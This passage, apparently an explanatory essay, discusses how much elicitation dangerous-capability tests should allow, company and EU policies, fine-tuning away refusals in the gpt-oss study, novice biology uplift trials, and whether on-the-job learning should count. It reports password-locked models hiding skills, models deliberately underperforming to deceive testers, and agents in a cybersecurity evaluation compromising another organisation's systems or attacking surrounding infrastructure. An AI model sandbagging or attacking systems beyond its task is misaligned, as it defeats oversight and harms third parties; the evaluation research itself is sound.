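The argument for allowing a lot of adaptation in these tests has five steps:

1. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the adaptation it had. Models that researchers had trained to hide their skills behind a password failed badly until someone adapted them.
2. People who want to misuse a model don't have to respect the testers' allowance. They can rewrite the prompt, build a harness, pay for more attempts and, if they have the weights, train the model further.
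3. Such changes can improve a model greatly at low cost, and people keep finding new ones after the test.
4. Missing a real danger could cost far more than a false alarm.
5. Testers should therefore give the model at least as much help as a realistic misuser could, and should treat a score just below the threshold as too close.

There is good evidence for the first three steps. The fourth depends on how bad the outcome could be. OpenAI's framework is about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Here is an example with invented numbers:

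- Stronger safeguards and a later release would cost $500 million.
- A severe attack would cost $200 billion.
- If the model is over the threshold and the company releases it without the safeguards, there is a 10 per cent chance of such an attack.
- The safeguards would prevent the attack.

Releasing an over-threshold model without the safeguards has an expected cost of $20 billion, 40 times the price of the safeguards. They are therefore worth paying for even if there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. But if the attack would cost $2 billion, the safeguards would cost more than they save, even for a model that is certainly over the threshold. The argument therefore supports testing this way for the gravest dangers, but not for every product.

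### What companies and the EU require

Under OpenAI's framework, testers try to approximate everything the expected misuser could get out of the model. They use its most capable settings, the best harnesses available and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they also fine-tune the model. OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound, because elicitation methods keep improving. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian law, repeats this and commits the company to adding safety margins.

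Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific. Testers "seek to apply appropriate" harnesses, test-time compute and other aids, depending on the threat. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It accepts that others may put much more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it, so its tests have to be conservative.

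Google makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than its own staff to speed up this research, so it may also use its own progress as evidence. The exception is sensible because engineers who spend all day trying to get useful work out of a model already elicit its capabilities thoroughly, while no company has staff who do the same for biological weapons.

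Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publishing its evidence in a report every three to six months. The policy sets no minimum amount of elicitation. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the most detailed terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. The elicitation must match both what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The code's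 examples of elicitation include fine-tuning the model and changing its test-time compute, harness, tools and prompts. Even skilled testers could wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability if it deliberately underperforms.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

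| Rules | Help for the model during testing | Allowance for uncertainty and later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As much as the expected misuser could arrange, with fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Results count as a lower bound; safety margins |
| Google | "Appropriate" harnesses, test-time compute and other aids | Alert thresholds and a safety buffer |
| Anthropic | "Significant effort", with no set amount | New reports every three to six months, and extra ones for much more capable models |
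| EU code | State of the art, at least matching misusers and expected use | A safety margin for later gains in ability and for abilities that testers missed |

Other companies promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of the twelve companies with published policies made commitments on elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The researchers scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and Google and Anthropic have since revised their policies.

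Every company did badly on defining how much risk it would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Standards that call for "appropriate" harnesses or "significant effort" have the same weakness. Two teams could meet such a standard with very different amounts of work and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Whose resources should testers match?

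The resources of realistic misusers set both a lower and an upper limit on how much elicitation testers should do. If people can reach a model only through a company's website, testers should try clever prompts, many attempts and ways around the model's refusals. They have less reason to change the model's weights, unless they think someone could steal the weights.

Tests against Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons should allow different amounts of adaptation, because the thresholds concern different people. The lower one covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a weapon that already exists. The higher one covers a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, that wants to make a new weapon. It depends on whether the model could replace a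 specialist whose expertise perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have.

When deciding how much help to give the model, testers should consider what a novice could obtain, including things that only an expert could make, because novices can borrow other people's work. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Someone who couldn't remove a model's refusals can download a copy from which an expert has removed them. Novices can also use a good harness that someone else built.

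### Margins for improvements after the test

Even a test that matches what today's misusers can do may be out of date in a few months. To deal with this, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, planned to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer of effective compute between a warning result and the dangerous level, and test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

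A model that scored just under the warning level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic would test it again after a fourfold increase, when it would still need 1.5 times as much. But this calculation holds only if the test found the model's full ability and nobody improves the elicitation later. Davidson and colleagues estimate that most of the enhancements they studied each improved performance on some tasks by more than a fivefold increase in compute would, so two of them together could use up the whole buffer without any further pre-training.

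Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. The new rules required testers to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic said that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also began allowing six months of improvements, rather than three, to build up between full assessments. The three-month interval had led teams to test frequently when they could have been developing better tests.

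These are good reasons, and a precise buffer based on poor science could give false confidence. But the change also made the policy harder to check. An auditor can verify that a company spent 1 per cent of its compute on elicitation, whereas people can argue indefinitely about what an adversary might do. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model without the stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds but did not specify a distance.

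Crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

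Another way to allow for uncertainty is to act before the tests are conclusive, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applying its strictest security rules to work involving the model. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

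On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

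If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have gone another 25 days without the extra protection. The second test was still worth building, because a misleadingly high score can lead a developer to restrict a useful model needlessly, even though it is less dangerous than a misleadingly low one. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

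### When anyone can change the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, limit their attempts and ban them. If someone discovers a dangerous new way to use the model, the company can add a safeguard that day. It loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then train away the refusals, fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose and run it as often as they like. The company can't recall the copies, so testers also have to consider methods that people may invent years later.

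OpenAI's framework therefore treats releasing a model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it, as a change that can require a new assessment. This came up in August 2025, when the company was preparing to release two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

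Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the main study, on the larger model. They wanted to know how dangerous it could become in the hands of a misuser who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from that threshold and they doubted that more fine-tuning would help much.

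They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run a second set of biology tests.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Result in biology |
|---|---|
| o3, on OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
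| o3, on SecureBio's tests | About the same on average |
| Open models, on OpenAI's tests | Generally the most capable, though some differences were within the noise |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better on average |
| Human experts | Better on one set of written questions, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols |

The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3 on the cybersecurity tests. Those tests had no human baseline, but the researchers expected that a professional could solve most of them.

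Results on one set of written biology questions show why testers remove refusals. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, the model scored above the human experts. Some of the improvement may have come from new knowledge, but the zero was still a poor measure of the model's ability. More elicitation did not always help, though, and taking a majority vote over several answers made no difference on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it.

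OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The researchers report that these findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so the comparison was unequal. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst those models could do. It also makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the error was on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 is useful only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below High. The study also estimates what OpenAI could do with the model in 2025, but the weights will still be available when people have better methods.

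Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every release is only 4 points better than the last, none of them seems to add much danger, but after five releases the best open model is 20 points more capable. Stelling and colleagues make the related criticism that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time.

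The Astra assessment was different because OpenAI kept the model's weights private, so it first had to consider misuse by someone with access through its own service. OpenAI's announcement reports results for Astra with the access that approved security testers would get, and it reports no attempt to fine-tune the model for attacks.

### What novices did with AI

The gpt-oss tests measured what a model could do on a computer. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work done by hand, and a model that answers questions well may not help much with that. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

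In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were randomly divided into two groups. One group could use AI models of that time, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted the same biology tasks in a real laboratory. The novices had little relevant practice. On a scale of laboratory experience from 0 to 30, the groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6, and about half of that came from pipetting. Their average for growing cells was 0.4 out of 6.

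AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent did so, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

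The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. Only about nine participants completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The pooled range includes both a slight disadvantage and a more than twofold benefit.

Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a large benefit when novices worked on a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with AI. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times seems to be an odds ratio, which would explain why it exceeds the ratio of these percentages.) On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a test with long written answers about viruses, where the AI group scored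 0.534 and the other group 0.582.

The two studies used different people and tasks, so they can't show exactly why the results differ. The most likely reason is that a model can often supply the whole answer to a question on a screen, while a person in a laboratory still has to do the work and notice when something goes wrong. If so, written tests like those in the gpt-oss study may overstate the danger from novices. A low score is a lower bound on what a model can do in the test, and even a high score doesn't guarantee as much help in practice.

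In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices therefore weren't getting everything they could from the models, and practice in using AI might have improved their results. This limits what Hong and colleagues' trial can show about misuse, because a determined person could spend months learning to work with a model and might start with a biology degree. OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with a basic relevant background, who may well have more training than the trial's participants did.

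The trial also can't show what later models would add. Laboratory trials are slow, and companies had replaced the models this one tested by the time it appeared in February 2026. OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology by August 2025, without waiting for such evidence.

### Can testers do too much?

If testers may use any method, a model's status can change even though the model stays the same. A company might find a model safe in March and discover in June that a new harness takes it over the threshold, which makes it hard for companies and regulators to plan. But the danger would have grown by June, because misusers could use the new harness too. A fixed allowance would make the score steadier but the estimate of the risk worse. A better way to get some stability is to keep the threshold fixed and repeat the test when methods improve. Retesting doesn't help with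 open weights, since it can't change what people have already downloaded.

Heavy elicitation is expensive, and few outside groups could afford a study like the one on gpt-oss. Companies save money by testing in stages. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and its safety group can ask for longer studies with experts if it needs more evidence. Google may use lighter tests to decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment. But if testers give a model too little help in the first stage, they may miss a dangerous capability and never run the fuller tests.

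Generous testing also makes companies hard to compare. A company with skilled testers will get higher scores from the same model than a careless one, so it may have to adopt costlier safeguards. This gives companies a reason not to try very hard. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, but someone with enough access and expertise has to judge whether a company has met that requirement.

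Critics can also object that the result may reflect the evaluators' skill. Some harnesses that Qian and colleagues studied answered most questions without consulting the model they were meant to help. This matters a great deal when deciding whether the model deserves credit for matching people, but less for safety, because people who misuse models can write code too. Testers need to know how much the model adds. If the same experts could do the task equally well without it, their success is no evidence that the model is dangerous.

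Some thresholds use the tools of an earlier year as a baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a novice's prospects with those of someone who has the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher weapons threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Testers can do the same by giving one group of experts the new model and a similar group an older model or none.

The objection somewhat weakens part of the evidence on Astra. The Critical threshold requires a model to work without human intervention, but experts led some of the assessments, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much guidance they gave. Astra's use of the two unreported flaws during the benchmark is easier to credit to the model.

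Testing can cause harm too. In 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later recreated similar conditions, with its safeguards off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when they couldn't solve the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet. As a precaution, Wallace and colleagues had kept their fine-tuned gpt-oss weights private and published only an outline of their method. Anyone who tests models this thoroughly needs similar security, which adds to the cost and further limits who can do it.

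## Should learning on the job count?

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure the most a model can do on one occasion. An employer usually wants someone for months or years, and cares more about how good a new employee becomes than how well they do on the first day. METR's maintainers, for example, fixed their own code much faster than contractors who were new to it. A comparison between people and AI can therefore depend on whether the AI may learn as it works and keep what it learns.

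### What a first-day test misses

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of this argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A user can correct a model, but the model loses the correction when the session ends.
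3. A developer could train a model for each part of a job, but would have to build exercises and marking for every part. People need only ordinary feedback.
4. A model may therefore beat a new employee at many separate tasks and still be the worse employee after six months.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad at first but improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs and showed it the results. By the next session, the model had lost what it had picked up about his style. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

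Patel added a laboratory example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day, so it wouldn't be worthwhile to build training for each one.

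The June essay draws on one person's experience with mid-2025 models, in a job where taste matters a lot. It is good evidence that those products lacked something useful, but weak evidence about how many jobs depend on it.

### Long contexts, notes and broad training

One reply is that a model doesn't need to remember anything if a company can supply its manuals, past work and corrections at the start of every session. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens at once, or roughly 25 novels. Supplying so much text gets expensive, and a long project eventually exceeds the limit. Software can summarise the older material, but Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo improvements they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reasons for them.

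A system can also write notes and read them in later sessions. Patel doubts that notes can convey the skills people learn through practice. But his example, the saxophone, is probably the hardest case for notes, because so much of the skill is in the player's lips and fingers. Much office work, by contrast, consists of text and rules, and a person who takes over a colleague's job often relies on handover notes too.

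The remaining reply is that broad training makes much of the learning unnecessary. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password experiments, guessed that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems. He also thought that something other than learning limited AI on most useful tasks, since the coding agents of June 2025 couldn't match people who had three hours. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, as METR's time horizons show. Fable 5 also needed much less help from its harness to play Pokémon than earlier Claude models did.

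Greenblatt also disagreed with Patel about the nature of the gap. He thought people learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work in much the same way. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each experience, but he saw these as differences of degree.

Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once, during training. The dispute is about how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one workplace. Broad training can teach a model accounting, but not which customers a particular firm has blacklisted. As models get better at everything else, this local knowledge may make up a larger share of experienced people's remaining advantage.

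### Where a system keeps what it learns

| Place | What changes | What persists | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model can see, including corrections | Nothing after the session, unless software saves it | Working memory |
| Files or notes | Stored facts, advice and programs | Everything written down, until someone edits or deletes it | A notebook or a set of home-made tools |
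| Weights | The model itself | The new skill, sometimes at the expense of old ones | Long-term memory and practised skill |

An agent's notes can contain more than a record of its past work. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness with separate stores for instructions, facts, executable procedures and descriptions of helper agents. Some entries last for one session, while others stay available in later ones. The harness keeps old versions, so a user can undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version, which isn't possible when an employee picks up a bad habit.

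The difficulty is keeping the notes correct. In Meta's *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), the agent revises the advice it used after each task, based on what happened. On three benchmarks, this did better than keeping the raw history or using other kinds of memory, partly because it corrected advice that was out of date or too general. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), an update takes effect only if it improves current work without breaking things the system could already do reliably.

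Changing a model's weights is the method most like human learning, but it can overwrite what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Low-rank adaptation reduces the problem by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Transformer compares this to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a few recipes but couldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. In Google's experimental HOPE model, some weights change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this approach probably just makes a model forget a little less.

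Learning on the job also makes a system's earlier test results less reliable. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made this point about safety tests at Davos in January 2026, and it applies equally to comparisons with people. A system tested in March may perform better or worse by June.

### Is a notebook a memory?

A dispute over the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) raised the question of whether notes should count. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

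An evaluator tests storage by telling the AI something new, such as a made-up cipher or a short story, giving it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asking it to use or recall the material in a new session with external tools switched off. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document search "capability contortions" because these techniques hide a weakness behind a strength. They argue that long contexts are inefficient and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking up facts in a database can't replace a memory that grows with use.

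The rule makes sense because they want to measure mental abilities, and psychologists don't let people use a notebook in a memory test either. They say explicitly that their definition doesn't measure economic value. The rule would be strange for a comparison at work, because employees may keep notes and look things up.

The zero is also weak evidence of how well the models could use notes. A model with frozen weights, a fresh session and no access to stored files can't recall yesterday's story, however capable it is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory might be a low-rank adapter that keeps adjusting the weights. But an adapter is also a file that software loads alongside an unchanged model. Counting an adapter as memory while excluding a text file makes sense only if the adapter can do something the text can't, such as store a skill that nobody can put into words, and an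 evaluator could test for that directly.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees that workarounds can inflate a score, but objects to testing a system only once and to giving every ability the same weight. He argues that a system that can't retain anything lacks something more basic than a slow system does. He proposes teaching a system new material and retesting it across several sessions without outside support, and he distinguishes aids that extend an ability from aids that replace a missing one. But his suggested weights don't fit his argument well. He gives long-term storage 7 per cent, so a system with no storage could score 93, compared with 90 under equal weights. Retesting is the more useful proposal, and an evaluator could do it both with and without outside support to see how much of the performance depends on it.

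### Learning a company's rules

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve with experience of one workplace. It used 24 groups of tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group had its own simulated business, with five training tasks and five test tasks. The businesses followed invented internal rules that a model couldn't know in advance, such as which sponsors get priority. Each training task involved some of the rules, and the test tasks combined them in new ways.

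Each agent wrote what it had learned into a file, and a fresh copy of the agent read the file before the test. The agents' weights never changed. Some agents saw the correct answers to the training tasks, some saw only their scores over three rounds of attempts, and some saw only the questions.

| Model | No training | Questions only | Scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
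| Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 55.1% | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 51.0% | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 43.6% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

Every model improved, by 2.6 to 16.4 points. However, the designers kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent that saw the correct answers improved by roughly 10 to 30 points. The large gains in the last column therefore partly reflect how they chose the tasks, and don't show how much agents would learn in an ordinary office. The differences between models and between kinds of feedback are more informative. DeepSeek's model learned the least, although it had the most room to improve. A one-sentence instruction to summarise the experience worked at least as well as more elaborate methods, so the quality of the notes seems to depend mostly on the model.

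Some of the agent's notes made it perform worse. On a group of court-administration tasks, DeepSeek's score fell from 48.4 to 39.8 per cent after it studied the correct answers. Several training cases had no fees, and from these it wrote itself a list of fees never to charge. A new clerk could make the same mistake, but would probably have a supervisor to ask.

Zhou and colleagues compare the agents with a ceiling of 91.6 per cent. In the main text they describe this as the score of a fully informed model, but in the appendix they explain that a non-expert person worked with GPT-5.5 on each task, with access to all the training materials and marking rules. The ceiling is a useful estimate of how much the agents could still improve, but it isn't a human baseline. The study didn't measure any human learners, so we can't tell from it whether a person would have learned the rules faster from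 the same five tasks. Five tasks also provide far less experience than the six months in Patel's example.

### Learning in the middle of a game

In *GDPevo*, agents studied before taking the test. Continual Harness, built by Seth Karten and others, lets a model learn while it plays a game, without restarting. The model stores facts, writes small reusable programs called skills, creates helper agents and edits its own instructions. A separate model call, the Refiner, regularly rereads the record of play and corrects all of these.

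*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that a harness starting with no stored knowledge or ready-made tools got through the early and middle parts of *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald* about as efficiently as a hand-built one. This partly answers the complaint that Pokémon results depend on the engineers, since here the model built much of the harness itself.

Karten's team then ran Continual Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 20.5 per cent at a cost of $774. Hermes, another harness using the same model, scored 8.3 per cent and cost $5,674. Hermes finished slightly more levels, 70 against 64, but it used 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it finished, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness.

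Part of that contrast comes from the rules of the experiment. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, so its average could not have come near 15. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions, which also made it more expensive. The difference in scores is more convincing, because ARC-AGI-3 gives almost no credit for levels completed very slowly anyway.

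Karten credits the saved skills and the Refiner. Saved skills produced 62 per cent of the actions, and over 80 per cent in some of the best games. Hermes wrote similar programs but nearly always threw them away after one use. Keeping the programs therefore probably helped, but Karten inferred this from records of play. Running the harness without skills, and then without the Refiner, would show how much each contributed.

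Other harnesses have since done far better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several that reached 99 or 100 per cent on the same public games by the end of July, one of them for $400. Many have the model write a program that simulates the game and then use it to plan. Another entry scored 63.1 per cent by carrying changed weights from one game to the next. This is arguably not extra preparation, because the human testers also played several games in a row and could take general lessons from one to another.

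### The answer depends on the period

Suppose a new employee and an AI each handle 100 cases a week. The employee gets 50 per cent right at first and improves by five points a week until reaching 90. The AI gets 75 per cent right and never improves.

A test on the first day would put the AI 25 percentage points ahead. The employee matches the AI's accuracy after five weeks, but by then has got about 62 fewer cases right in total. After eight weeks, when the employee reaches 90 per cent, the employee has got 560 cases right and the AI 600. From then on the employee gets 15 more cases right each week than the AI, so the totals are equal after about 10.7 weeks.

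An AI that learns slowly on the job might gain one percentage point a week until it reaches 85 per cent, while one that learns faster might gain two points a week until it reaches 95 per cent.

| Correct cases after | Employee | AI that never improves | AI that learns slowly | AI that learns faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 240 | 300 | 308 | 316 |
| 12 weeks | 920 | 900 | 970 | 1,040 |
| 26 weeks | 2,180 | 1,950 | 2,160 | 2,370 |
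| 52 weeks | 4,520 | 3,900 | 4,370 | 4,840 |

The employee overtakes the slow learner in weekly accuracy after just over six weeks, but in total only after 22 weeks. The faster learner stays ahead of the employee throughout. All three AIs would score the same on the first day, so someone who tested them only then would have no way to choose between them.

The first-day score is a reasonable guide for a three-week holiday job. For a permanent job, I think on-the-job learning should count for both sides, and the AI should keep any notes or weight changes it would keep in real use. Otherwise we would be comparing an experienced person with an AI on its first day. If the people are new to the job, the AI shouldn't start with notes from months of doing it.

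### One learner, many copies

These totals compare one person with one AI, but a company may need a hundred of either. In the example, each employee gets 160 fewer cases right during the first eight weeks than they would have at 90 per cent. For a hundred employees, that is 16,000 cases. The slow-learning AI gets 50 fewer right over its first ten weeks than it would have at its final level. If a hundred copies learned separately, the total shortfall would be 5,000 cases. If one copy learned first and the others started with its notes, it would still be 50.

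The costs in *GDPevo* show the same effect. Having Opus 4.8 learn from the correct answers in one group of tasks cost $2.56. Spread over the five test tasks, this added 51 cents to the $1.36 each task otherwise cost. Spread over 1,000 similar tasks, it would add about a quarter of a cent each. The learning might therefore seem expensive to an employer looking at one AI worker but negligible across the whole organisation.

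Patel expects this to matter enormously. He imagines AI workers that do different jobs and send what they learn back to a central model, which would then know how to do all of those jobs. Sharing lessons is already easy when they are text notes, because copying a file is exact and takes almost no effort. Combining them is harder, since two copies of the AI may have reached opposite conclusions.

Lessons from one workplace may not suit another. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents notes from a different kind of business, notes based on correct answers lowered scores in five cases out of six. Notes based on the agents' own attempts and scores did less harm and sometimes helped. The test covered only three groups of tasks, so the pattern may not hold in general, but it fits Patel's claim that much of what people learn at work is specific to their workplace. A company with a hundred identical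 jobs would save far more by sharing notes than one with a hundred different jobs.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a hundred copies had used DeepSeek's notes on court fees, they would all have followed the same wrong rule. A hundred clerks would make mistakes too, but probably different ones, and some would notice that their colleagues were still charging fees.

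## How should an evaluator choose and report the allowance?

An evaluator should first settle what the result is for, because the right allowance depends on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts with this step. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, Britain and the EU. The guide calls for marking all models' answers by the same criteria, but allows evaluators to vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model can do.

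### Four purposes

| Purpose | What to allow the AI | Whom to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a product as sold | Default settings, the tools that come with it, and prompts a typical customer would write | People working with their usual tools |
| Estimating what a determined user could achieve | The best available harness, many attempts, and fine-tuning if the user could do it | Similar users without the model |
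| Measuring how readily a system learns something new | A fixed number of examples of an unfamiliar task | People who see the same examples |
| Forecasting the replacement of human work | Whatever an employer would pay for, including on-the-job learning | Experienced workers in that job |

A test of a product as sold shows what customers can expect this month. If most customers write a page of instructions before they start, the test should include one. Such a test doesn't show whether the model could do more, or how much of the score comes from the company's software.

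When the evaluator gives a model everything a determined user could arrange, success shows that someone with those resources could do the task, but failure shows only that this much effort wasn't enough. Neither result is much evidence of what ordinary users could do. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so one test may not represent them all.

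To measure learning, the evaluator has to count the examples and test both the system and the people before and after seeing them. The result might support the claim that a system improved as much as people did after 20 examples, but it wouldn't show which would be better after a year. The material also has to be new to the system, which outsiders often can't check.

A forecast about jobs needs the longest test, because the test should cover the whole job, including the cost of supervising the AI and correcting its mistakes. Even if the AI clearly won, the test would show only that it could do that job at today's prices. Employers may still be slow to switch, and next year's AI may need less adaptation.

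The International Network's guide is most useful for the first two purposes. It covers automatically marked tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents and for studies of how much AI helps its users.

### A $20,000 preparation

Suppose an insurer wants to sort claims under new rules. An AI sorts 40 per cent of them correctly from the instructions alone, and 85 per cent after engineers spend $20,000 adapting it. People get 60 per cent right without training and 80 per cent after ten hours of practice.

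| Claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The AI matches people without preparation | No, it is 20 points behind |
| The AI with $20,000 of adaptation beats people with ten hours of practice | Yes, by 5 points |
| The AI is 25 points better than people | Only if "people" means untrained people, while the AI has had its full preparation |
| The AI is better than experts | Unknown, because nobody tested people with more than ten hours of practice |
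| The AI learns faster than people | No, because nobody counted the examples each side needed |

These four scores also leave out how the AI got from 40 to 85 per cent. Suppose the engineers had tested it along the way:

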